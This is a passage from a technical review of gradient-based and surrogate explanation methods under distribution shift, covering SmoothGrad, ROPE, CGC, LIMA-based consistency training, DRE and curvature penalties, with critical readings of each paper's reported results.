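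But local detail sometimes matters. Suppose a bank's score climbs from 0 to 1 within a $10 band around an income threshold and is flat elsewhere. With σ = $200, the averaged gradient is 2.0 per $1,000 of income for an applicant at the threshold and practically 0 for one who is $1,000 short. With σ = $5,000, the two applicants get 0.080 and 0.078. These scores are more stable, but they no longer show that a tiny raise would help only the first applicant. They are also hard to compute, because with 50 copies, about 96% of runs would miss the band and return exactly 0.

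Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much detail smoothing removes from saliency maps. If S(ω) is the share of a map's power at spatial frequency ω, its expected frequency is

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

Grainy maps have a high EF. The difference in EF between the raw gradient and the smoothed one is their proxy for the "explanation gap", the distance between the real model and the smoother model that SmoothGrad in effect explains. The values below are multiplied by 10⁴:

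| Network | EF, raw gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design, trained with a smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

ReLU is the common activation function max(0, z), which has a sharp corner at zero. SmoothGrad changes the maps of the roughest network most, which fits Tan and Tian's result. But the proxy doesn't account for position, so moving a whole map from the cow to the grass beside it would leave EF unchanged. A small gap therefore doesn't establish that a map is faithful.

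*Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) points out that the trade-off is sensitive to SmoothGrad's main hyperparameter, σ, so it is worth tuning σ on the shifted data. One can raise it from a small value until the attributions are steady enough, stopping earlier if the deletion score gets worse. Whether SmoothGrad also helps after retraining is a separate question, because retraining changes the model.

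### Fitting a surrogate to the worst shift

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around one input. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) introduced ROPE, a method that fits surrogates to whole datasets and makes them robust to shift. They describe it as the first attempt at explanations that are robust to a general class of shifts.

The motivating example has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are perfectly correlated in the training data. The black box B outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0. A surrogate that outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 agrees with B on every training example but uses the wrong feature. If the features later become independent, and each is positive half the time, agreement falls to 50%.

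An ordinary surrogate E minimises the average loss ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over the training distribution p. ROPE instead minimises the loss under the worst shift δ from an allowed set Δ:

minimise over E: max over δ in Δ of [ average over x from p of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

Here δ moves every input by the same amount, as if all the patients in a hospital were five years older. This worst case can be intractable, so the method minimises an upper bound:

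minimise over E: average over x from p of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

Each input now gets its own worst δ. That makes the objective more pessimistic, but it also covers changes in spread or correlation, provided no input moves further than Δ allows. The set is

Δ = { δ : Σᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ s₀ and |δᵢ| ≤ δ_max for every i }

The intention is that at most s₀ features change, each by a small amount. Counting changed features would make the set non-convex, so Lakkaraju and colleagues limit the total change instead. (The substitute contains all the intended shifts only if δ_max is at most 1, so the scale of the features matters.)

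The surrogate that uses x₁ does badly on this objective, because moving x₁ alone changes its output but not B's. More generally, if ℓ is the absolute error and the upper bound is at most ε, then when one feature changes by an allowed amount, the changes in E and B differ by at most 2ε on average.

For linear surrogates, the fitting is a form of adversarial training:

1. Take a training input x and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x.
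2. Find the δ in Δ that raises the loss most, treating the loss as linear near x. This means moving the features with the largest gradients by δ_max each until the total reaches s₀.
3. Adjust the surrogate's coefficients to reduce the loss at x + δ, and repeat with another input.

Strictly speaking, the first step also needs the gradient of B. A random forest has no useful gradient, so its users would have to drop or estimate that term.

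The rule-based version produces a decision set, a collection of rules such as "if age ≥ 45 and …, then high risk". Rules can't be optimized with gradients, so the algorithm samples k shifts and counts a rule as wrong on an input if B disagrees with it under any of them. It then searches for a limited number of rules that cover many inputs and are rarely wrong.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested both versions on 31,000 bail defendants from two US states, 19,000 students from two school districts and 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. They fitted each explanation on one group and evaluated it on the other. Fidelity was the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box, a five-layer neural network, gave the same answer. The table shows fidelity on the first group, then on the second:

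| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE (ordinary decision sets) | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, a linear model per cluster | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
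| ROPE, a decision set per cluster | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The paper emphasises the percentage drop in fidelity, which can mislead. On the bail data, the single linear model loses only 3% of its fidelity and LIME loses 19%, but LIME still agrees with the network more often after the shift (0.64 against 0.59). The clustered versions are better than every baseline on the shifted data, but some of that advantage may come from the clustering, because the paper doesn't compare them with clustered surrogates fitted in the ordinary way. The LIME and SHAP results also come from an unusual use of those methods, in which a few local explanations stand in for the whole dataset.

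Another experiment tested attributions more directly. The researchers trained a logistic regression on one state's bail data, treated it as the black box, and built explanations of it from the other state's data. The distance between the true and recovered coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When they added a little noise to synthetic data and refitted the explanations, ROPE's were 18% to 21% more similar to the originals than those of the other methods.

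### After 2020

Later researchers applied robust surrogates to other kinds of data. *Explainers in the Wild* (2021) adapts LIME-style surrogates to distorted images. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does the same for networks that classify graphs. It also checks whether the surrogate still behaves like the original model, a check that every surrogate needs. The sets of graphs that the surrogate and the original classified correctly overlapped by 92.6%, 78.1% and 79.5% on three datasets. At 78% overlap, some explanations of the surrogate may well be wrong about the original.

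The result of such a check depends on the test inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares a surrogate with a simple reference predictor. In one experiment, the surrogate's advantage was markedly smaller near the input it was meant to explain than across the whole neighbourhood.

ROPE prepares for shifts in advance. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, wait for the shift and then adapt the explainer. They work with explainers that attribute a language model's output to learned internal features instead of input words. Such an explainer approximates the model's internal activations h as

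ĥ = W·z + b

where z records how active each feature is and the columns of W are the features' directions. On new kinds of text, h moves into directions that W covers poorly. The method finds the main directions of about 2,000 unlabelled new activations, rotates W onto them, and refits W and b by regularised least squares with z fixed. This took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2.

On financial filings, adapting the explainer raised its normalised comprehensiveness for GPT-2 from 1.025 to 1.618, while training a new explainer on 100 million tokens reached only 1.034. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts designed to induce hallucinations, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The rotation alone can do harm. On the same kind of prompts, it aligned GPT-2's explainer perfectly with the new directions but lowered comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.44.

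It is worth checking that an explainer has got worse before adapting it. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* reports that the fidelity of a fixed fraud detector's explanations fell by 9.1% over four time windows. Fidelity here is the change in the detector's score when the top five features are replaced with typical values. Those features' share of total importance in the explanations also fell, from 0.18 to 0.17. If the detector had come to rely on more features, replacing the top five would change its score less, and part of the fidelity decline would occur even if the explanations were accurate.

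### Choosing image regions under uncertainty

Some image explainers select a few regions instead of scoring every pixel. They cut the picture into patches or superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels) and repeatedly add the region that most increases an objective F(S), where S is the set selected so far. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, use

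F(S) = μ₁·confidence + μ₂·effectiveness + μ₃·consistency + μ₄·collaboration

The last three terms come from an earlier method. They favour regions that are not redundant, match the predicted class, and matter jointly. The confidence term is new, and it takes four steps:

1. Add random noise to the network's weights, scaled to the spread of weights in each layer. The noise is stronger for inputs whose internal features are far from the training average.
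2. Compute the size of the output's gradient at each layer, and average over several noisy versions of the network.
3. Measure how unusual these sizes are compared with those for training images. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between layers.
4. Rescale the result to between 0 and 1 within the batch, and subtract it from 1.

The method needs no extra training, but it runs the network many times. Because of the rescaling, an image's confidence score also depends on the other images in the batch.

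The researchers paired each in-distribution dataset with three kinds of OOD data. For a classifier of bird species from the CUB dataset, these were a related set (other North American birds), a complementary set (50 non-animal classes from CIFAR-100) and a transformed set (CUB images with noise and distortions). With one kind of superpixel, the scores before and after adding the new term were:

| Test images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
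|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.0272 → 0.0266 |
| North American birds | 0.523 → 0.556 | 0.0170 → 0.0163 |
| Non-animal classes | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.0256 → 0.0256 |
| Transformed CUB | 0.368 → 0.380 | 0.0176 → 0.0173 |

Most of the loss under shift remains despite the gains. The gap in insertion score between CUB and the other birds narrowed only from 0.20 to 0.18, and the gap between CUB and the transformed images stayed at 0.36. The non-animal row is hard to interpret because a bird classifier has no correct class for an object such as a sweet pepper.

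The object detection experiments used COCO as the in-distribution set, CIFAR-100 as the related set, iNaturalist as the complementary set, and blurred or rotated COCO images as the transformed set. Insertion scores improved in all eight comparisons, from 0.351 to 0.373 on COCO and from 0.044 to 0.088 on transformed COCO with the same superpixels. Deletion scores got worse in seven of the eight, rising from 0.028 to 0.105 on CIFAR-100. The selected regions were better at producing a detection on their own, but removing them left more of the detection score intact. Gupta and colleagues measured fidelity, not stability, so their results don't show that the explanations vary less from one input to the next.

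### When the model relies on the background

Suppose a classifier's score for "cow" is 0.2·(animal) + 0.8·(grass), and nearly all the training photographs of cows show both. The gradient is (0.2, 0.8) at every input, so it is stable, and SmoothGrad returns it unchanged for any σ. An ordinary surrogate might put most of the weight on the animal, because the two features occur together. A surrogate fitted to the worst shift would put most of it on the grass, as the classifier does. An auditor can then see that the classifier relies on grass, but it will still give low scores to cows on beaches.

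A surrogate's high fidelity to a model is not evidence that the model is good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a network trained on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate's fidelity fell to 0.289 for the poorest tenth, where the network was highly nonlinear. Fidelity held steady for the richest tenth, although the network's fit to the task had changed.

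An explainer should be judged by whether its maps show what the classifier used, not by whether they fall on the object. Gupta and colleagues treat background regions in the maps of shifted bird photographs as a failure and tighter maps as an improvement. But if the classifier was using branches and sky, the map that included the background was the accurate one. Insertion scores are better evidence because they depend on the classifier's output. A direct test is to paste the animal onto a different background and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the classifier is relying on the background, and the model needs different training because no setting of the explainer will fix that.

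## Training a model so that explanations agree across distributions

One way to train a classifier away from the background is to penalise attributions that change when the object in the picture has not. The training objective then has the form

classification loss + λ · D(φ(x′), φ*)

where x′ is a changed input, φ* is the attribution it ought to have, and D is a distance between attributions. The hard part is finding φ*. If x′ is a flipped copy of a training image, φ* is the flipped attribution of the original. A photograph from another camera in another place has no original, so a method for natural shift has to construct a substitute.

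### Flipped and cropped copies

Let t be a transformation that does not affect the label, such as a horizontal flip. The attributions of the two copies agree if

φ(t(x)) ≈ t(φ(x))

A network can satisfy this without using the object at all. A map with one blob in the exact centre looks the same after a flip, and so does a uniform map. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, rule out these solutions by also comparing each map with the maps of other images. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), adds this loss for every image x in a batch:

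L = −log [ exp(s(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s(xⱼ) is the cosine similarity between t(φ(x)) and the Grad-CAM map of a randomly flipped, scaled and cropped copy of image xⱼ. The sum includes x itself, and τ is a constant (0.5 in the experiments). The loss is small when t(φ(x)) matches the map of x's own copy and differs from the maps of the other images' copies.

ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, had a loss of 2.64 on new ImageNet images when trained with CGC, compared with 3.15 after ordinary training. In batches of 32, a loss of 3.47 would mean that an image's two maps are no more alike than the maps of unrelated images, and the lowest possible loss is 1.65. CGC therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over ordinary training. The share of the heat inside the object's bounding box rose from 55% to 72%, and the insertion score rose from 0.486 to 0.522. Accuracy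 fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, and by 3.4 points for the smaller ResNet-18.

A cow classifier that relies only on grass can pass this test too. Flipping the picture moves the grass to the other side, and the highlight moves with it. The grass also differs between photographs, so their maps differ too.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested CGC on brain scans covering three types of tumour. With CGC, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%, and the share of heat inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Among the fidelity scores, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a score based on removing whole regions stayed at 0.57. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from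 information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the scan somebody chose, so the maps could consistently highlight the wrong evidence. Akter and colleagues used a single training seed and did not quantify consistency, which is CGC's direct aim, so their study can't show whether CGC achieved it.

### Matching the search for evidence

If Grad-CAM is a poor guide to what the network used, making its maps consistent may not make the network consistent. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, therefore train on LIMA, one of the region-selecting explainers described earlier. They fine-tune a pretrained network as follows:

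1. Cut the image into 16 regions and hide them all.
2. Reveal one region at a time, always choosing the one that gives the highest score Ψ, until the predicted class has a probability of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions r₁, …, r_k.
3. Flip both the image and the list.
4. Update the network so that the same search on the flipped image would find the corresponding regions in the same order.

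Ψ is the sum of the class probability given only the revealed regions, a measure of the network's overall confidence, and one minus the class probability when those regions are hidden.

An order is not differentiable, but the scores behind it are. The penalty has two parts:

L_rank = average over i and r of max(0, qᵢ(r) − qᵢ(rᵢ) + δ)

L_stop = max(0, 0.7 − p + δ)

At step i, the first i − 1 regions on the list are visible, and qᵢ(r) is the value of Ψ if r comes next. The average covers every rival r that is still hidden. With a margin δ of 0.05, if the listed region scores 0.50, a rival at 0.48 gives a penalty of 0.03 and a rival at 0.40 gives none. In the second part, p is the probability of the class when all k listed regions of the flipped image are visible.

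The full objective is the classification loss plus λ(L_rank + L_stop). The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and only if the listed regions cover a small area. This filter excludes some bad targets, but it would still admit an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small patch of grass.

Jiao and colleagues tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. Stability is the overlap between the regions LIMA selects before and after a flip:

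| Network and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16, CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B/16, Jiao and colleagues | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16, baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L/16, CGC | 90.08% | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
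| ViT-L/16, Jiao and colleagues | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

The method lowers accuracy by less than 0.3 points for both networks, compared with 1.0 and 2.1 for CGC. The other columns probably overstate the method's advantage, because LIMA supplies both its training targets and the scores. CGC was trained on maps from a gradient-based explainer, so a LIMA score is a harder test for it.

The stability score has a further problem. It is the shared area divided by the combined area, with a reduction if the combined area exceeds two-thirds of the image. Training shrank the selected regions of ViT-B/16 from 55% of the image to 31%. Two random selections of 55% each would score roughly 0.08, because the reduction applies, while two random selections of 31% would score about 0.18. A good part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 may therefore come from smaller regions and not from better agreement.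 (Even the size of the regions is uncertain, since other tables in the paper give 24% and 37% for what appears to be the same network.)

The fidelity gains also need a control. The penalty trains the network to recognise partly hidden images, which is the ability the insertion metric measures, so the network might score higher for almost any sensible order of regions. Scoring regions in a random order on the same network would show how much of the gain comes from the explanation.

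The gains were smaller when measured with a second explainer, the gradient-based Grad-ECLIP. For ViT-B/16, the share of the explanation inside the object's bounding box rose from 55% to 68% with LIMA but only from 74% to 75% with Grad-ECLIP, and the rate at which the Grad-ECLIP map pointed to the object fell slightly. For ViT-L/16, the Grad-ECLIP share rose from 45% to 51%, but CGC did equally well.

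Accuracy on transformed images is the best evidence that the network itself changed, because it does not depend on any explainer. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by an average of 0.55 points across crops, rotations, distortions and changes of scale, and fell by 0.12 points on ordinary images. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, gained 0.33 points and lost 0.30. These effects are small for a method that roughly doubles training time, from 2.6 to 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet, even though it applies the penalty only once every 20 iterations. It needs much less memory than CGC (39 GB against 64 GB) because it never differentiates a gradient.

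Gupta and colleagues found that region-selecting explainers of this kind perform poorly under distribution shift. Jiao and colleagues compute their targets on training images, where this problem is smallest, but anyone who fine-tunes on shifted images should first check the fidelity of the targets.

### Corrupted copies

Flips and crops do not resemble fog or a worse camera. *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cugu, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) uses 22 corruptions, including fog, blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The method assumes that these corruptions leave the object in place, so it uses the clean image's attention map as the target for the corrupted image's map.

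The maps are class activation maps, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM. The method rescales each map so that its values sum to 1, and then compares the clean map M with the corrupted one M̂ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(M, M̂) = ½ Σ M·log(M/A) + ½ Σ M̂·log(M̂/A), where A = (M + M̂)/2

The divergence is 0 if the maps are identical. Another term penalises concentrated maps for classes that are not in the image, because a network often highlights a specific spot even for an absent class.

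The experiments train on photographs and test on other kinds of image. In the PACS benchmark these are paintings, cartoons and sketches. A second benchmark trains on photographs from the COCO dataset and tests on six styles. Average accuracy on the unseen styles was:

| Training of ResNet-18 | PACS | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| With corrupted copies | 47.1% | 58.6% |
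| With corrupted copies and map consistency | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| With both, and the absent-class term | 48.2% | 60.0% |

On PACS, the corrupted copies alone account for 13.8 of the 14.9 points gained. The consistency penalty alone lowered accuracy, and the full method's 1.1-point advantage over the corrupted copies is smaller than its standard deviation between runs, 2.8 points. On the much larger DomainNet benchmark, the advantage was 0.2 points. The case for the penalty is strongest on COCO, where the full method gained 1.4 points and varied little between runs.

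Anyone who tests a consistency penalty should compare the resulting model with one trained on the same altered images without the penalty. Cugu and colleagues did this for accuracy. They show example explanation maps but report no stability or fidelity scores, so it remains unclear whether the explanations became more reliable.

### Mixing images from different domains

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, took on natural shift. They first measured the problem on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. Each location served in turn as the unseen test domain. With ordinary training (ERM), the insertion score of the Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on unseen ones, a fall of 25%. (The four familiar-location scores in the supplement actually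 average 0.783, which hardly changes the result.)

A small fall is not necessarily a good sign. The score for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method for finding predictors that work equally well in every domain, fell by only 0.092, from 0.612 to 0.520, but both values were below ERM's.

The second test used Urban Land, a table of geographic data from nine world regions. The researchers scored how well the input gradients agreed with scientific knowledge about urban growth. The average score fell from 0.535 to −0.113 when the model was tested on a new region. The drop was small in Oceania (0.944 to 0.855) and much larger in North Africa (0.545 to −0.707).

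Their remedy is Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE). It begins with a constraint: minimise the classification loss, provided that explanations for the same label agree across domains. For an image x from one domain and an image x′ with the same label from another, a naive version would be

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x), y), subject to D(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ ε

This doesn't work directly for photographs, because correct maps differ whenever the two animals stand in different places. DRE instead turns the earlier mixed-sample check into a training signal. It blends the two images with a random weight β between 0 and 1:

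x̃ = βx + (1 − β)x′

Both animals are now faintly visible, each in its own place. The target is the same blend of the two original explanations:

φ̃ = βφ(x) + (1 − β)φ(x′)

The distance between this target and the explanation the model really gives for the blended image is the distributional explanation consistency (DEC) loss:

DEC = D(φ(x̃), φ̃)

For example, suppose the picture has three regions (left, right and background), the map of x is (1, 0, 0) and the map of x′ is (0, 1, 0). With β = 0.6, the target is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the model attends only to the more visible animal in the blend and returns (1, 0, 0), the sum of absolute differences is 0.8. Training pushes the model to use both animals in proportion to their visibility.

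Diffuse maps could also be consistent, so DRE adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute attribution scores, which favours explanations with few large values. Replacing the hard constraint with a penalty gives the full objective:

classification loss + λ · DEC + γ · ‖φ‖₁

The defaults are λ = 1.0 and γ = 0.1. One training step then looks like this:

1. Draw an image from one training domain and an image with the same label from another.
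2. Draw β and blend the images.
3. Compute the attributions of both originals and of the blend, with Grad-CAM for images or input gradients for tables.
4. Add up the three terms of the objective and update the network.

The method needs at least two training domains and a record of each image's domain. It doesn't require object masks or any images from the future domain. The trained model runs like any other, without blending.

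### What DRE improved

On unseen locations in Terra Incognita, DRE reached a fidelity of 0.644 and an accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 0.584 and 46.1% for ERM, relative gains of 10% and 15%. ERM's fidelity on familiar locations was 0.778, so DRE recovered about three-tenths of the fidelity that ERM lost under the shift.

The published summaries give different figures. The slides by Li and colleagues list gains of 4.7% in fidelity and 5.1% in accuracy. The fidelity gain is the difference in percentage points from GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-performing domain and scored 0.597. The accuracy gain likewise implies a comparison with a competitor at 47.9%, not with ERM. Some percentages in the paper's text do not match its tables, so it is safer to recompute them.

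The gains elsewhere were uneven. The slides report that accuracy improved by only 1.0 points on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with five shared classes. For Urban Land, they list gains of 18.5% in prediction and 29.2% in scientific consistency. Training took 33.1 minutes, compared with 18.4 for ERM. Most of that 80% increase presumably comes from computing the extra attributions and differentiating them again during the update.

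Li and colleagues also report DEC as an evaluation score, and DRE does best on it. This is weak evidence, because DRE trains on DEC and its competitors do not. Their results also suggest that DEC is a poor measure on its own. On Terra Incognita, CGC was the baseline with the second-best DEC but had the worst fidelity of all. In the ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, the version with the L1 penalty but no consistency loss had the lowest DEC (0.364), but its fidelity and accuracy were worse than the full method's.

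A likely reason is scale, which also distorts the Explanation Reliability Index. Unless the metric normalises the maps first, the L1 penalty can lower DEC by shrinking every attribution, without making the explanations agree more. Two tables in the paper also give different DEC values for DRE on the same test domain. The fidelity and accuracy results are therefore more reliable than the DEC results.

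### Later attempts to reproduce the gains

Two later groups reran DRE as a baseline, and neither found a clear advantage. One was Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose own method in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* reuses the mixing idea. They trained on one VLCS collection at a time and tested on the other three. Over the 12 combinations, DRE averaged 60.7% and ERM 61.5%.

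Some of those numbers look like copying errors. DRE has the same accuracy, 34.75%, when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09 as it does the other way round. Its accuracies also match in both directions for two other pairs of collections. Without these six combinations, the averages are 66.5% for DRE and 66.1% for ERM, so which method has the higher average depends on the doubtful entries.

This was not a fair test in any case, because DRE takes its signal from differences between training domains and here it had only one. The same objection applies to the other rerun, in which Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They then tested it on corrupted images and on six shifted sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions, unusual viewpoints and generated pictures:

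| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on six shifted sets | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 81.4% | 35.2% | 40.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | 34.5% | 42.0 |
| DRE | 78.8% | 34.3% | 49.7 |
| CGC | 82.5% | 36.9% | 39.0 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 82.6% | 38.1% | 38.8 |

DRE is worse than the pretrained network in every column, though here it used a different explainer from the original and only two passes through the data. At least, the gains on Terra Incognita do not automatically carry over to a large pretrained transformer and a dataset without separate domains.

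The last row also needs caution, because Jiao and colleagues used a lower learning rate for their own method (0.00005) than for CGC (0.0002). Ordinary fine-tuning also appears to have used 0.0002. It lowered accuracy on sketches from 35.4% to 29.3%, and a high learning rate can cause that kind of damage. Part of their method's advantage under shift may therefore come from its lower learning rate.

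### A background detector with no consistency loss

Consistency doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones. Let f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂ be a linear model, where x₁ measures how much the animal looks like a cow and x₂ measures how much the background looks like a meadow. The input gradient is (a, b) for every image, blended or not. The blended target is β(a, b) + (1 − β)(a, b) = (a, b), so DEC is 0 for any a and b, including a = 0, where the model ignores the animal.

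The L1 penalty does not help, and it can make matters worse. Suppose the background gives a stronger signal than the animal, so that every training cow has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and every camel has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2:

| Model (a, b) | Output for a training cow | DEC | L1 penalty | Output for a cow with a camel's background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Background only (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

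Both models fit the training data equally well. The one that uses only the background scores better on the full DRE objective, but it misclassifies the cow in the last column.

Real image models are not linear, and DRE uses Grad-CAM to explain them, but the same thing can happen. For example, a network's last layer might measure how green each part of the picture is, and the network might average those values to get a score for "cow". Its Grad-CAM map is then the greenness map times a positive constant. Blending two photographs blends their greenness, so the consistency loss is again 0. But an object detector may well have a positive loss, because blending produces half-transparent animals, which are unlike anything it has learned to recognise.

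This is compatible with the gains on Terra Incognita, but it limits what can explain them. In these examples, only the classification loss can favour the animal over the background, and it does so only if the background varies across the training domains. If cows stand on grass at one location and on sand at another, a model that relies on grass makes mistakes in training, so ERM already discourages this to some extent. DRE may strengthen that effect in a nonlinear network. If every location shows cows on grass, however, neither the labels nor the consistency loss identifies grass as the wrong feature, and that information must come from another source, such as a mask that marks the animal.

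## Penalising changes in attribution under small input perturbations

A consistency loss is easier to construct if the input changes only by a perturbation δ too small to matter. The right target is then the original input's attribution, so the loss needs no flipping, blending or domain labels. Researchers developed this approach to defend against attackers. Some have also suggested that it helps under natural shift, although such shifts are rarely small.

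### Why curvature matters

The model's curvature, given by its matrix H of second derivatives, limits how far a perturbation can move the gradient:

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* · ‖δ‖

where H* is the largest norm of H on the straight line from x to x + δ.

A single hidden unit shows what can make H* large. Suppose a perturbation moves the unit's input z from −0.1 to 0.1. If the unit is a ReLU, its output rises by only 0.1, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The softplus function is a ReLU with a rounded corner:

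softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which changes at a rate of at most β/4. A smaller β makes the corner rounder.

| Activation | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 | Change in slope | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Softplus, β = 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The bound is nearly exact at β = 5 but useless at β = 50, where it equals 2.5, because a slope that lies between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1.

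Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can exploit high curvature to control a heatmap. They altered photographs almost imperceptibly so that the heatmap matched any picture they chose, including a line of text, while the network's output hardly changed. They proposed keeping the ReLU network for predictions and computing the explanation from a copy with softplus units, which, like SmoothGrad, explains a smoother model than the one in use.

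Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the training instead. They used softplus units, weight decay (because large weights allow high curvature) and a penalty on ‖H(x)‖², the sum of the squared entries of H. Calculating H in full takes one backward pass per pixel, so they drew a random vector v and differentiated v · ∇f(x) to get Hv. The squared length of Hv equals ‖H‖² on average, and each draw takes only two backward passes. The penalty cannot work with ReLUs because their second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the corner, which makes the penalty 0 even if the gradient jumps nearby.

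The researchers added faint random noise to test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and correlated the explanations before and after. Using all three measures raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for input gradients, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Moderate weight decay also improved accuracy slightly, while strong settings of any of the three reduced it.

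Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. If δ has length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, the gradient typically changes by about ε‖H‖/√d, but in the worst direction it can change by as much as ε‖H‖. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the worst-case change can be 55 times the typical one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how attributions respond to random noise, such as that from a camera, than about how they respond to an attack.

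### Training against the worst perturbation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the attacker into the training loop. Their method, RAR, minimises the average over the training data of

ℓ(x, y) + λ · max over x′ within ε of x of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here IG(x, x′) is Integrated Gradients applied to the loss, with the training image x as the baseline. It divides the change in loss from x to x′ among the pixels, and the L1 norm sums the absolute values of these shares.

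By completeness, the shares sum to ℓ(x′, y) − ℓ(x, y). If the objective used this sum instead of the norm, with λ = 1, it would equal the highest loss near x. Ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks on predictions, minimises that loss. RAR differs from adversarial training when shares cancel out. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one pixel and lowers it by 3 through another. The sum is 0 but the norm is 6, so RAR penalises a perturbation that adversarial training does not.

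Each training step has two parts:

1. Keep the network fixed and move x′ uphill on the inner term in several small steps, staying within ε of x.
2. Keep x′ fixed and update the network's weights to reduce the whole objective.

A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, combines both ideas by minimising the largest value of ℓ(x′, y) + c·‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, where c is a constant. Both versions are hard to optimise because training requires differentiating gradients. At the end of training on handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training was less stable with deeper networks.

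Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, replaced the penalty with two others. The first concerns the shape of the maps:

KL(U ‖ P_runner-up) − KL(U ‖ P_true)

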